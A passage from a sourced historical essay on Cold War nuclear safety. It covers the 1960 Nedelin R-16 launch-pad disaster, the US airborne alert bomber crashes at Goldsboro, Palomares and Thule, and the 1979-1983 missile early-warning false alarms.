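Work stopped at about six that evening. RussianSpaceWeb says the managers then gave everyone the night off, while Lorenzo von Matterhorn says the engineers worked until morning, after three days with hardly a break. Either way, they spent the 24th repairing a fuelled and leaking missile.

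The launch crew no longer trusted the control panel, so they carried a separate battery up the service ladder and used it to burst the second stage's membranes. Tests that should have been done one after another ran alongside launch preparations. By one account, the only diagram of the electrical system never reached the pad because guards turned away the engineer carrying it.

The State Commission had a viewing stand 800 metres from the pad. When the crew announced another 30-minute delay, Nedelin was driven to the pad to find out why, and his staff followed. Eyewitnesses said that the Kremlin had telephoned at least twice that day to ask when the missile would fly. Gerchik sent for a chair, and Nedelin sat down 15 to 20 metres from the rocket. A. I. Sokolov, a general who headed a military research institute, suggested he move further away. Nedelin called him a coward, and Sokolov took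 offence and left for Moscow, which probably saved his life.

### How the engine fired

A rocket's valves and engines must operate in a fixed order. On the R-16, a stepping switch called the programming current distributor, or PTR, sent the commands as it moved from one position to the next. After tests that day, it was still in its last position, the one for a missile already launched. Someone in the command bunker noticed and asked whether to move it back to zero, and someone else told him to go ahead. Khrushchev's son Sergei reported the exchange in his memoirs, citing a witness who had overheard it.

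Moving the switch would have done nothing if the missile's own power had been off, but the crew had already turned on the batteries in both stages, possibly because they worried about how the batteries would perform in the cold. The second stage's membranes had also burst, which left only one valve between the propellants and the combustion chamber. As the switch returned to zero, it triggered the command that opened this valve. The designers had included that command as a backup in case the main system failed to light the second-stage engine in flight, but they had included nothing to block it on the ground.

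The engine lit at 18:45, about half an hour before the planned launch. Its flame burned into the full tanks of the first stage, and a fireball up to 120 metres across covered the pad. People with burning clothes ran across melting tar, and the fence around the pad stopped some of them. Others jumped into pits, where the fumes suffocated them. The fire lasted two hours.

Yangel survived because a general had invited him for a cigarette a few minutes earlier. Two engineers had gone along, apparently hoping to persuade him to postpone the launch again. When Yangel saw the explosion from outside the launch area, he tried to run back, and his companions had to restrain him.

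### How many died

About 250 people were near the missile when it exploded. The explosion killed Konoplev and two of Yangel's deputies. Yevgeny Ostashev, who was not involved with the R-16, also died. He had come to get Nedelin's signature on papers for a new R-7 launch site.

An official list from the end of October 1960 names 74 people killed and 49 injured. RussianSpaceWeb adds 16 who died in hospital in the following months and two soldiers whose bodies searchers found outside the site after the list was complete, for a total of 92. In 1994 a state commission reported 78 deaths, counting the same 74 but only four in hospital. The Russian Emergencies Ministry's *День, когда не стартуют ракеты на Байконуре* (2024) still gives 78 as the official figure.

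Chertok's count of 126 deaths is higher than the count of 92, and it is not clear where the additional deaths come from. Many bodies were burned past recognition, and some people at the pad had no reason to be there, so a list based on duty rosters could easily have missed some of the dead. The Space Review gives a range of 60 to 150. Of the exact figures, 92 is the easiest to check because it rests on a list of names and an explanation for each later addition, but it may be too low.

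### Brezhnev's commission

Khrushchev sent Leonid Brezhnev, who would replace him as Soviet leader four years later, to investigate with a group of officials. They reached the pad by nine the next morning. According to his son, Khrushchev had warned them not to rush to judgment.

The investigating commission found that the managers had been too confident that a complex missile would behave safely, and had made decisions without proper analysis. It attributed the fire directly to a flaw in the control system's design, which allowed the second-stage valve to operate during preparations on the ground. It also concluded that the fire would not have happened if the crew had reset a switch before turning on the missile's batteries. NOVA Online's *Mishaps of the Space Age* blames a bad wiring connection instead, but the commission's account is probably more reliable because it had access to the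 wreckage and the surviving witnesses.

The commission recommended further tests of the control system, a review of the order of work before launch and better safety measures. Little published evidence shows how fully the range carried out these recommendations.

Brezhnev told the staff at Baikonur that the investigating commission did not intend to punish anyone. "All guilty had been punished already," he reportedly said. Many of the people who might have faced charges were dead, including Nedelin and Konoplev. But Yangel was alive, and he had sent the missile to Baikonur with known defects. The government still wanted his missile, which may have been reason enough not to punish him. The investigators were also close to the work they were judging. One of them, Konstantin Rudnev, ran the state committee for defence technology, and his deputy had sat on Nedelin's commission and was dying of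 burns.

The R-16 first flew on 2 February 1961. Accounts disagree about whether that flight succeeded, but nobody was hurt. It still came about five months ahead of the original date, so the programme had not needed the November launch to stay on schedule. The missile entered service in November 1961, and the Soviet Union had deployed 202 of them by 1965.

### The plane crash

On 26 October Soviet newspapers announced that Nedelin had died in an aeroplane crash. The authorities advised the families of the other victims to give the same explanation. The authorities buried 84 soldiers and officers in a mass grave in the town that served the range, and the grave had no memorial for three years. Even the local doctors had to demand several times that the army tell them which chemical had poisoned their patients before it did.

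News of the explosion leaked almost at once, but in pieces. In December 1960, an Italian news agency reported a rocket explosion and named Nedelin among the dead. The Washington Post's *Soviet Secret Weapon Killed 300 in '60 Blast* (1965) repeated a British report that put the death toll about three times too high. Khrushchev mentioned the accident in his memoirs, but Time's *On Soviet Missile Development* places it among the failures of Korolev's R-7.

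The American writer James Oberg suggested in 1981 that a rocket bound for Mars had exploded, since two Mars launches had failed earlier in October 1960. He later gave evidence against this theory in an article that Encyclopedia Astronautica reproduces. The ships that tracked the Mars probes had already turned for home before the explosion, and Yangel did not work on those rockets. The CIA had identified the missile as an R-16 by October 1965 but did not publish this. The Soviet public learned what had happened when the magazine *Ogonyok* printed an account in April 1989.

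Yangel's engineers corrected the R-16 despite the secrecy, because the commission had told them what went wrong. But secrecy kept the lesson from people outside the programme who handled similar propellants, including Americans.

### Nedelin or the system

Most accounts give Nedelin the central role in the disaster. He brought the date forward, refused to drain the missile and sat beside it, which made it very hard for anyone junior to leave. If he had stayed at the viewing stand and let Gerchik clear the pad, the engine might well have fired anyway, but it would have killed far fewer people.

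Some of the witnesses had reasons to blame Nedelin. Gerchik had been responsible for safety on the range. Chertok worked for Korolev, Yangel's competitor, although he criticised Yangel as well as Nedelin. Blaming a dead marshal was also convenient for the others involved. Nedelin's associates said he went to the pad out of dedication to the programme.

Abiin, Maricle-Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2015), in *The Russian R-16 Nedelin Disaster*, argue that the main cause was a systemic flaw in safety management, which they trace to cultural and political values. Much of the evidence supports them. Nedelin did not design the membranes or the control system. Several other members of the commission had the rank and knowledge to support Titov's objection on 23 October, but none did. Judging by the calls from the Kremlin, Nedelin was also not the only one in a hurry.

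But Yangel had a safer Soviet example and chose not to follow it. Korolev's crews had practised on a model before they fuelled a real missile.

The pressure also continued after Nedelin's death. Brezhnev's commission, which had just blamed the managers for acting without thorough analysis, recommended repairing the pad within 10 to 15 days and resuming the tests in November, but the tests did not resume until February.

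## Nuclear-armed bombers kept in the air, 1958–1968

General Thomas Power worried about Soviet missiles like the R-16 years before any were ready to fire. In July 1957 he took charge of Strategic Air Command (SAC), the part of the US Air Force that would have carried out most of an American nuclear attack. Soviet bombers would need hours to reach his airfields, but he expected missiles to cut the warning to "a mere fraction of an hour", as he wrote to his crews that November. He assumed that the Soviets would strike SAC first because they could not risk its retaliation. SAC's own history reprints the letter (Strategic Air Command, 1991).

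His first answer was ground alert, which kept some bombers loaded on the runway with their crews close by. It began on 1 October 1957, and the next month Power told reporters that the planes could take off within 15 minutes. But in an October letter (Strategic Air Command, 1957), he had told the Air Force's chief of staff that SAC had 129 bombers on alert and that the last of those in the United States would need up to two hours to get airborne, compared with a missile's half-hour flight.

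The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records a White House briefing on four ways to protect SAC, which were ground alert, spreading the bombers over more airfields, hardening the bases, and airborne alert. Airborne alert, which meant keeping nuclear-armed bombers in flight at all times, depended least on warning of an attack.

Power wanted the airborne alert for other reasons too. Burr (2010) writes in *The Air Force versus Hollywood* that Power thought the flights would strengthen American diplomacy, and that they suited a plan to strike first, since the bombers would already be closer to their targets. Speaking to Congress in February 1959, Power said of the alert, "We must impress Mr. Khrushchev that we have it".

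Bombers had a clear advantage over missiles because their crews could turn back. SAC's crews flew to a set point and went no further without a coded order. General Thomas White, the Air Force's chief of staff, relied on this in March 1958 when he argued, in the State Department's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, that SAC could launch its alert bombers on a doubtful radar warning "without the slightest risk should the alert prove to be false". This procedure probably did make an accidental war less likely, but loaded bombers could still crash.

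### From Head Start to Chrome Dome

The first trial, Head Start, ran from Loring Air Force Base in Maine between September and December 1958. A B-52 took off every six hours and flew for about 20 hours over Canada and Greenland, so that three bombers with two weapons each were always within reach of Soviet targets. One B-52 had caught fire at Loring in June, and another crashed into a farmhouse near the base days before the trial began. John McCone, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to confine the flights to Loring so that if a bomber crashed on take-off or landing and scattered radioactive material, it would contaminate only one base.

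Burr says Eisenhower did not allow live weapons on board until mid-October. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *DOD Maneuver of Special Munitions* (1958), a progress report prepared for the president, gives the date as 3 October and is more reliable because officials wrote it within weeks. In the rest of that month, 108 of the 116 scheduled bombers took off and none had an accident. Air Force leaders sent SAC's own report on the trial back for rewriting. The final version still did not settle how many bombers SAC could keep in the air or how badly constant flying would wear them out.

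SAC kept five bombers aloft in a second trial in spring 1959, and by 1961 had flown more than 6,000 such missions. On 18 January 1961 Washington let SAC announce the flights, provided it called them "airborne indoctrination training". The crews were training, but they carried live bombs and could have gone to war.

About a dozen bombers now flew each day, and the route into the Canadian Arctic was becoming dangerously crowded, so SAC redesigned the operation as Chrome Dome. University of Toronto's *Chrome Dome* dates the redesigned operation from 6 November 1961. One route circled Canada and Alaska, and another crossed the Atlantic to the Mediterranean. Each flight lasted about 24 hours, and tankers refuelled the bombers on the way.

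A B-52 also circled over Thule, an American base in Greenland with radar for detecting Soviet missiles. If the radar went silent, the crew could tell headquarters whether an attack had destroyed it. *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland* (Kristensen, 2004) estimates that four to eight nuclear bombs were in Greenland's airspace continuously for almost a decade. The United States did not inform the Danish government, which ruled Greenland and had a policy against nuclear weapons there.

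During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, SAC raised the number of flights to as many as 75 a day. It flew 2,088 in a month without a serious accident, and Kennedy gave Power a plaque for flight safety. But one month without a crash was weak evidence that the flights were safe. Between 1961 and 1968 SAC flew perhaps 25,000 airborne alert missions and lost five bombers in connection with them, or about one per 5,000 missions. At that rate, SAC had about a two-in-three chance of flying 2,088 missions without a crash.

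### Always and never

Commanders wanted a weapon that would always explode when the president ordered it and never at any other time. These aims conflict because every lock, pin or switch that prevents an accidental explosion is another part that can jam or break in war.

Until the late 1950s, crews carried the bomb's nuclear core in a separate capsule and inserted it only when they needed to. Without the core, a crash could set off the bomb's ordinary explosive but could not cause a nuclear explosion. Inserting the capsule took time, so designers moved to "sealed-pit" weapons, with the nuclear material permanently inside. Head Start bombers carried these weapons.

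A sealed-pit weapon works by implosion. Ordinary explosive surrounds the nuclear core, and detonators all over the explosive's surface must fire together to squeeze the core evenly. If a fire or impact sets off the explosive at a single point, the core should blow apart and scatter plutonium or uranium without a nuclear explosion. The remaining danger was that a crash might send current to all the detonators at once.

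In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff dismissed the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion as a "negligible factor" because four separate controls had to operate before the weapon could explode, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). A briefing officer told Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero". Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned instead that a crash could scatter plutonium widely enough to require evacuation and a clean-up. An official statement to the public that February was milder, calling it unlikely that anyone would inhale a dangerous amount, according to the Press' *Report On Dangers Of Nuclear Weapon Mishap* (1958).

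Weapons engineers were more candid in private. In a 1959 study for Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of American bombs, the physicist Carl Carlson called safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". He thought useful weapons could not be absolutely safe. He also warned that the United States or another country might mistake an accidental explosion for the start of a war.

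Power also accepted the trade-off, but wanted to settle it differently. In February 1959 he wrote of "a point of balance" between safety and fast, reliable weapons. He disliked some safety arrangements, including the cords (lanyards) that pulled out a bomb's safety pins as it fell.

### Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961, six days after SAC's announcement, the right wing of a B-52 on airborne alert failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina. The bomber broke up in the air, killing three of its eight crew, and two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell out, each with a yield of several megatons. An explosion on the ground would have spread fallout over the eastern United States much as Bravo had spread it over the Marshall Islands.

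When a crew deliberately dropped a Mark 39 bomb, lanyards pulled out its pins, a generator supplied power, and a parachute slowed the bomb while a timer ran. The timer then started a high-voltage battery for firing the detonators. These steps could set off the bomb only if the crew had also turned a switch from "safe" to "arm".

As the aircraft broke up, it pulled the pins from the first bomb, as a deliberate drop would have. The parachute opened, the bomb went through its arming steps, and it landed almost intact. The switch was still set to "safe", and there was no nuclear explosion.

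The second bomb's parachute did not open, so its timer never started the battery. The bomb hit the ground at full speed and broke apart. The impact wrecked the contacts inside the same type of switch that had saved the first bomb and turned its indicator to "armed". A part containing uranium sank into waterlogged farmland. The Air Force dug down 50 feet without finding it, then bought the right to stop anyone else from digging there.

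Sandia's investigators reported within weeks that the switch on the first bomb had worked as intended. In *DoD nuclear mishaps*, an official compilation, Reese also credits such devices with preventing the weapons from arming. McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, was much more alarmed and said a few years later that "literally the failure of two wires to cross" had prevented a nuclear explosion.

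Parker Jones, who supervised weapon safety work at Sandia, reviewed the accident in 1969 and similarly concluded that a single low-voltage switch had stood between the country and a catastrophe. He thought a short circuit during the bomber's break-up could plausibly have armed the bomb. The National Security Archive adds that the same type of switch had failed in other incidents. The technical record has been hard even for specialists to interpret. The Archive first said the second bomb had come closer to detonating, then corrected itself two days later after hearing from Eric Schlosser, who had written a history of nuclear accidents.

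Both readings of the accident fit the facts, since the switch prevented a detonation and nothing else on the first bomb would have. But the Joint Chiefs had based their confidence on four separate controls, and the crash had defeated the others together. Sandia's investigators recommended quickly removing the lanyards from every bomb of that family on airborne alert.

Seven weeks later another B-52 on alert lost cabin pressure, descended, ran out of fuel and crashed near Yuba City, California. Its two bombs tore loose but did not explode. SAC's 1991 history omits both crashes and states that alert operations continued without incident until 1966.

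### Palomares

On 17 January 1966, a B-52 approached a tanker off the Spanish coast for its third refuelling. The bomber came in slightly too fast, and the tanker's boom struck its frame and broke off the left wing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* (2011). Seven of the 11 men in the two aircraft died. Three of the bomber's four hydrogen bombs landed around the village of Palomares, and the fourth fell into the Mediterranean.

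The explosive in two of the bombs went off when they hit the ground, scattering plutonium as Strauss had predicted. (The National Security Archive says three, but Reese accounts for all four: the explosive in two went off, one was found on land, and one was found in the sea.) More than 1,600 Air Force personnel worked on the clean-up, and crews shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation to the United States.

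The US Navy searched for the fourth bomb with more than 30 ships and a small submarine, and recovered it on 7 April. Until then, Air Force press officers referred to it as "the thing that is not a bomb" because their rules forbade them to confirm that nuclear weapons were present.

### Thule

The crew of the bomber that crashed at Thule on 21 January 1968 had been monitoring the radar there. Extra seat cushions placed too close to a heat source caught fire. The crew used up their extinguishers and bailed out over the ice, and six of the seven survived.

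The B-52 hit the sea ice about seven miles from the runway and burned with its four bombs, which together held more than 13 pounds of plutonium. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that about half of the plutonium spilled onto the blackened ice and most of the rest stayed in the wreckage. Workers removed 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow, water and debris, at temperatures around minus 25 degrees Fahrenheit. One uranium component was never found. The Danish scholar Svend Aage Christensen says it was about the size of a marshal's baton, and he rejects a BBC report that a whole bomb had gone missing.

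Denmark held a national election within two days of the crash. Kristensen quotes the American embassy urging Washington to say that the crew had "diverted" to Thule, so that nobody would realise bombers flew there routinely.

The crash site also exposed a weakness in the plan. If the bomber had fallen on the radar station, SAC would have lost at once both the station and the aircraft meant to report why it had gone silent. SAC might then have concluded that an attack had begun, the kind of mistake Carlson had described nine years earlier. A nuclear explosion there, however unlikely, would have been even harder to tell from an attack.

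### How officials set the odds

The first attempts to set an acceptable risk of accidental nuclear explosions used natural disasters as a benchmark. A 1957 Sandia report borrowed its method from an Army study of the frequency and harm of natural disasters in the United States over half a century. Hellman, a Stanford professor, explains in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report* that the rule allowed accidental nuclear explosions to kill, on average, about as many Americans a year as hurricanes, tornadoes and earthquakes did. He does not endorse the rule. In an article for the Federation of American Scientists, he applied it to nuclear terrorism and found that it would tolerate a risk of up to 0.5 per cent a year, or one explosion in two centuries.

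A rule like this treats a death from a bomb as equivalent to a death from a storm, even though people build bombs and an accidental nuclear explosion, unlike a natural disaster, could be mistaken for a Soviet attack.

In 1959 Carlson put the chance of a weapon exploding spontaneously, excluding human error, at one in 100 million. He had gathered accident records from the armed services, which were reluctant to share them, but records of accidents without a nuclear explosion are not enough to establish a probability that small. Engineers usually calculate one by multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards. If four independent safeguards each fail once in a hundred times, all four will fail together once in 100 million times. At Goldsboro one event defeated several safeguards at once, so their failures were not independent and this calculation would not have been valid.

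*On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958) addressed part of what Carlson's figure left out. Fred Iklé worked at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force. He is remembered more for the two remedies he proposed than for any estimate of the odds. One was locks on the weapons, and the other was more sensors to keep a weapon from firing until it had gone through conditions that only authorised use would produce.

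After Palomares and Thule, officials set a limit on the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion. According to the National Security Archive, the limit was one in a million a year for an arsenal of at least 10,000 weapons, which works out to about one in ten billion a year for each weapon. It was a design target, not a measurement of the risk from existing weapons, and it came too late to apply to the flights.

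Five B-52s carrying 14 bombs crashed in the seven years from Goldsboro to Thule, including one on its way home from alert duty in 1964. That is about two bombs a year, so to keep the yearly risk of a nuclear explosion below one in a million, each bomb would have needed less than one chance in two million of causing one in a crash. Nobody could have shown that, least of all for a bomb whose last safeguard was a single switch. The absence of a nuclear explosion is weak evidence that the bombs were safe. If each had had one chance in 20 of causing one, there would still have been almost an even chance that none of the 14 did.

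In the mid-1970s Sandia's experts admitted that they could not calculate how unsafe a weapon was in some kinds of accident. Senior officials decided that more studies and gradual improvement would be enough, because no accidental nuclear explosion had ever happened. The experts objected and named four weapons that needed urgent attention. These included the B28, the type of bomb that fell at Palomares and Thule, and the B53, which the alert bombers also carried.

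Engineers eventually found a better solution to the always-or-never problem. Reese describes "strong links", switches that close only when they receive a unique signal, and "weak links", parts without which the detonators cannot fire. In a fire or crash, a weak link is designed to break before a strong link can fail in the closed position, which disables the weapon.

### Why the flights stopped

From the start, Navy officers argued that bombers should be on airborne alert only in periods of tension, and that the Pentagon should first work out the alert's cost and its effect on the bombers' readiness. Eisenhower allowed trials and training but not the permanent airborne force that Power wanted.

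In 1966 McNamara made the most serious attempt to end the flights. He argued that missiles and new warning radars had made them unnecessary, and that stopping would save well over $100 million a year. SAC and the Joint Chiefs resisted, and the two sides settled on about four bombers a day. McNamara and the Joint Chiefs also disagreed about other parts of the budget. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he proposed keeping 43 per cent of the bomber force on alert, while the Joint Chiefs recommended 53 per cent.

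Air & Space Forces Magazine says SAC had already cut the flights to four before Palomares. SAC's own counts, taken on the last day of each year, show 12 bombers still in the air 17 days before the accident:

| End of year | B-52s in flight on alert | ICBMs on alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 6 | 5 |
| 1961 | 10 | 26 |
| 1962 | 12 | 143 |
| 1963 | 11 | 426 |
| 1964 | 9 | 864 |
| 1965 | 12 | 829 |
| 1966 | 3 | 887 |
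| 1967 | 4 | 955 |
| 1968 | 0 | 978 |

The Defense Department later attributed the end of airborne alert to the accidents, the rising cost, and the arrival of missiles that could survive an attack and respond quickly. According to SAC's history, the accidents "alone were insufficient to end it".

Missiles were the best military reason to end the flights. By 1964 hundreds of them stood in underground silos, where they were far better protected than bombers on a runway and could launch within minutes. Power's 1957 argument had lost most of its force by then, yet SAC kept about as many bombers in the air for two more years.

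The crash at Thule forced the decision to stop, and the missiles already on alert made that decision easy to accept. On 22 January 1968, the day after the crash, Strategic Air Command ordered the nuclear weapons off its airborne bombers. Cost can explain why McNamara wanted to stop the flights, but it had been an objection since the trials, and the number of missiles on alert hardly changed between 1967 and 1968, so neither explains the timing.

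SAC kept sending unarmed bombers to watch the Thule radar, and by the end of 1969 it had moved their route out of Greenland's airspace. Its other bombers stayed on ground alert until September 1991.

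## Missiles ready to fire on warning: the Cuban crisis and the false alarms

When Strategic Air Command took its nuclear weapons out of the air in January 1968, it relied more than ever on missiles in underground silos. Unlike bombers, these missiles could not turn back after a false warning. The silos were also fixed in place, and by the end of the 1960s American planners expected Soviet missiles to become accurate and numerous enough to destroy them. One response was launch on warning, which means being ready to fire missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed.

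### The minutes available

How long leaders would have to decide depended on the sensors. The American figures below come from the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), and the Soviet figure comes from *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000).

| Sensor | What it detects | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| American satellites, from the early 1970s | Heat from rocket engines | 25 to 30 minutes |
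| American radars in the far north, from the early 1960s | ICBM warheads in flight | About 15 minutes |
| American coastal radars | Missiles from submarines | 3 to 7 minutes |
| Soviet radars | Warheads rising above the horizon | Up to 15 minutes |

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate, described how the Americans used the warning time. Satellites gave the first sign of a launch, and radars, which work on a different physical principle, confirmed or contradicted it. Officers compared the results at four command posts. The main one was NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, inside a mountain in Colorado. If anything looked like a launch, the officers held a telephone conference. A possible threat brought in more senior officers, and the last step was a conference with the president, who would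 decide whether to fire. In 1979 the duty officers held 1,544 routine conferences and 78 more about possible threats to North America.

Firing the missiles also took time. A 1975 RAND report, published by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's order. If the attack came from Soviet territory, that left perhaps 20 minutes to check the warning, find the president and decide. Submarines could attack the command posts much sooner. A 1981 Pentagon study of such an attack found that the first strikes on American communications would come only three and a half minutes after the first missile left the water, and rated the chance of launching in time "extremely low".

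American officials disagreed about whether to prepare to launch on warning at all. The arms negotiator Paul Nitze said in 1970 that doing so would be "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis, but he thought the threat to the silos might force Washington into it. An obvious objection was that submarines could still destroy the Soviet Union after the loss of every silo, so the president did not need to launch the missiles within minutes to save them. McNamara opposed launch on warning from the start. By one account, he told an Air Force general that the United States would never do it while Kennedy was president, even if that meant building 10,000 missiles.

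### Cuba, October 1962

Khrushchev had only a few dozen ICBMs in 1962, which was one reason he sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, within reach of much of the United States. Kennedy learned of them on 16 October. He was unwilling to let them stay, but he held off the air strike his generals wanted and announced a naval blockade on 22 October.

Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's adviser and speechwriter, later reported that the president had put the odds of the Soviets going to war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, thought in retrospect that the risk of nuclear war might have been as large as one in a hundred. These are estimates of slightly different events, and neither man had a method for making them. But if Kennedy meant what Sorensen reported, he knowingly ran an enormous risk over missiles that, in McNamara's view at the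 time, hardly changed the military balance. Kennedy also did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons.

The alert that backed up the blockade was also dangerous. On 24 October SAC went to DEFCON 2, one step short of war, and General Power announced the alert to his crews in an uncoded message that the Soviets could hear.

During the Cuban crisis, the Air Force hurried its first Minuteman missiles, which were nearly ready, into service at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Older ICBMs needed fuelling before launch, but the Minuteman burned solid fuel, and a full set of 20 could leave their silos within 30 seconds. Air Force Secretary Eugene Zuckert assured Kennedy that "unusual safety conditions" applied and that launching the missiles would take hours. The National Security Archive says he was wrong and the missiles could have launched immediately.

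The political scientist Scott Sagan explained why in his book *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Crews in separate control centres were supposed to agree before any launch, but the second centre wasn't finished. Air Force and contractor staff improvised procedures that, in Sagan's judgement, seriously compromised safety.

Sagan also found that on 26 October the Air Force fired an Atlas ICBM over the Pacific from Vandenberg, its test base in California. The test had been scheduled before the crisis, and nobody cancelled it, although crews had meanwhile fitted nuclear warheads to other missiles there. Soviet observers who knew about the warheads could easily have misread the launch.

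The last of these episodes came on 28 October, the day of the second Soviet nuclear test in space. Just before nine in the morning, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, told NORAD that a missile from Cuba would hit near Tampa, Florida, at 9.02. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, the operators had been running a test tape that simulated a missile attack from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon. Other radars that should have covered the same sky were not working, and the office that should have told the operators about the satellite had been given other duties because of the crisis. NORAD waited, and there was no explosion at Tampa.

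### Simulated missiles, November 1979

Launch on warning entered the American war plan on 1 October 1979, under the name "launch under attack". Its supporters mainly wanted Soviet planners to doubt that a first strike could succeed. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, objected that autumn. In a memorandum since published by the National Security Archive, he argued that the warning systems could not reliably show whether Soviet missiles were heading for the American silos.

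At four in the morning on 3 October, the Pentagon telephoned Odom to say that a submarine had launched a missile off the coast of Oregon. Odom wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The warning was false; a radar had picked up a spent rocket falling out of orbit.

On 9 November, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching. Bomber crews prepared to take off, NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him.

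The documents behind *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* suggest that the cause was less simple than the usual explanation, repeated by the Union of Concerned Scientists, that a technician put a training tape into the wrong computer. Engineers were testing software on one of NORAD's own computers by simulating a Soviet attack, and the simulated missiles appeared on the live displays by a route that nobody could later reproduce. Four months afterwards, NORAD's commander still could not say whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but its superiors had refused for lack of money.

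The test data ran for three minutes, and NORAD needed eight minutes to be confident that there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. A check with the radar stations, which had detected no missiles, stopped the alarm. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that relations with Moscow were calm enough for officers to be sceptical from the start.

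Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that the mistake was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The American reply called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on the Soviet Union, thought the reply gratuitously insulting. He wrote that false alerts were not rare and that the "complacency" about them disturbed him.

### A 46-cent chip, June 1980

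At 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's screen showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. SAC's officers called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but the duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 ICBMs. The Pentagon's screen showed different numbers, and at one point indicated that 220 missiles had already landed.

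Hart and Goldwater found that within minutes every command post had concluded that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern, and the posts were seeing different attacks. The Pentagon's duty officer nevertheless called a higher-level conference to close the matter. That conference triggered prepared precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. The episode lasted about half an hour.

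A failing 46-cent chip in a communications device caused the false alarm. NORAD sent the other posts a continuous message to check that the lines were open, in the same format as a real attack report but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's officers could not see the error because they had no display of what they were sending. On 6 June engineers ran the same equipment to find the fault. The error recurred, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time.

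The best-known story about these alarms comes from the 1996 memoirs of Robert Gates, a former CIA director. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to strike back and was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called again to say that the other warning systems showed nothing. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates this to November 1979, and Kimball (2019) to 3 June 1980. The November alarm came in mid-morning in Washington, so June is much more likely. If Gates was right, the alarm was still reaching the White House after the officers who raised it were sure it was false.

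Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had come nowhere near starting a war, because the people in the system had corrected the machines' errors. That is fair as far as launching missiles goes, but they also noticed "an air of confusion" at the command posts and wondered whether the same officers would have recognised a real attack that began with stray data. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter that another fault might someday cause another false alert, and that NORAD had not managed to make the suspected chip fail again in tests.

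### Stanislav Petrov, September 1983

The Soviet Union had rushed its own early-warning satellites into service by the end of 1982. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, one of them reported a missile launch from Malmstrom, the base where the first Minutemen had gone on alert in 1962, and then four more launches. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the satellite command centre near Moscow, had about ten minutes to judge whether the launches were real, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018).

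The alarm came a few weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner, when the United States was about to station new missiles in Europe. Petrov decided that it was false because he had learned in briefings that an American attack would be massive, and he thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. Soviet radars also showed nothing, though warheads launched from Montana would not have come into their view for some minutes. "Nobody would be able to correct my mistake if I had made one," he told the BBC in an interview (*Stanislav Petrov*). He could relax only about 23 minutes later, when no missiles had arrived (Sweeney, 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*).

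Forden and his colleagues think the satellite detected sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and the Montana missile fields lined up so that high clouds could reflect the light like mirrors into sensors meant to detect rocket flames. The designers had chosen a low viewing angle to keep such light out. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same fields from a different direction. Investigators criticised Petrov for not keeping up his log during the alarm.

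Popular accounts treat Stanislav Petrov as the last barrier before a Soviet launch, and the Union of Concerned Scientists calls his judgement one of the few safety links. The physicist Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, disagrees. In *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (2022) he points out that the computer sent such alarms up the chain of command automatically, and that there were three more levels above Petrov's centre. Podvig thinks some of them would certainly have recognised the error. He still gives Petrov full credit for insisting that the computer was wrong without knowing what his superiors would do.

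Podvig's case depends on how the Soviet Union planned to retaliate. *Does Russia have a launch-on-warning posture?* (2019) cites evidence including handwritten notes by Gennady Khromov, an official who had worked on Soviet missile programmes since the 1960s. Khromov wrote that leaders could order a launch only after the first nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Before that, they could issue a "preliminary command", which unlocked the forces but did not launch any missiles. In the 1980s the Soviet Union spent heavily on hardening missiles so that they could take off during an attack.

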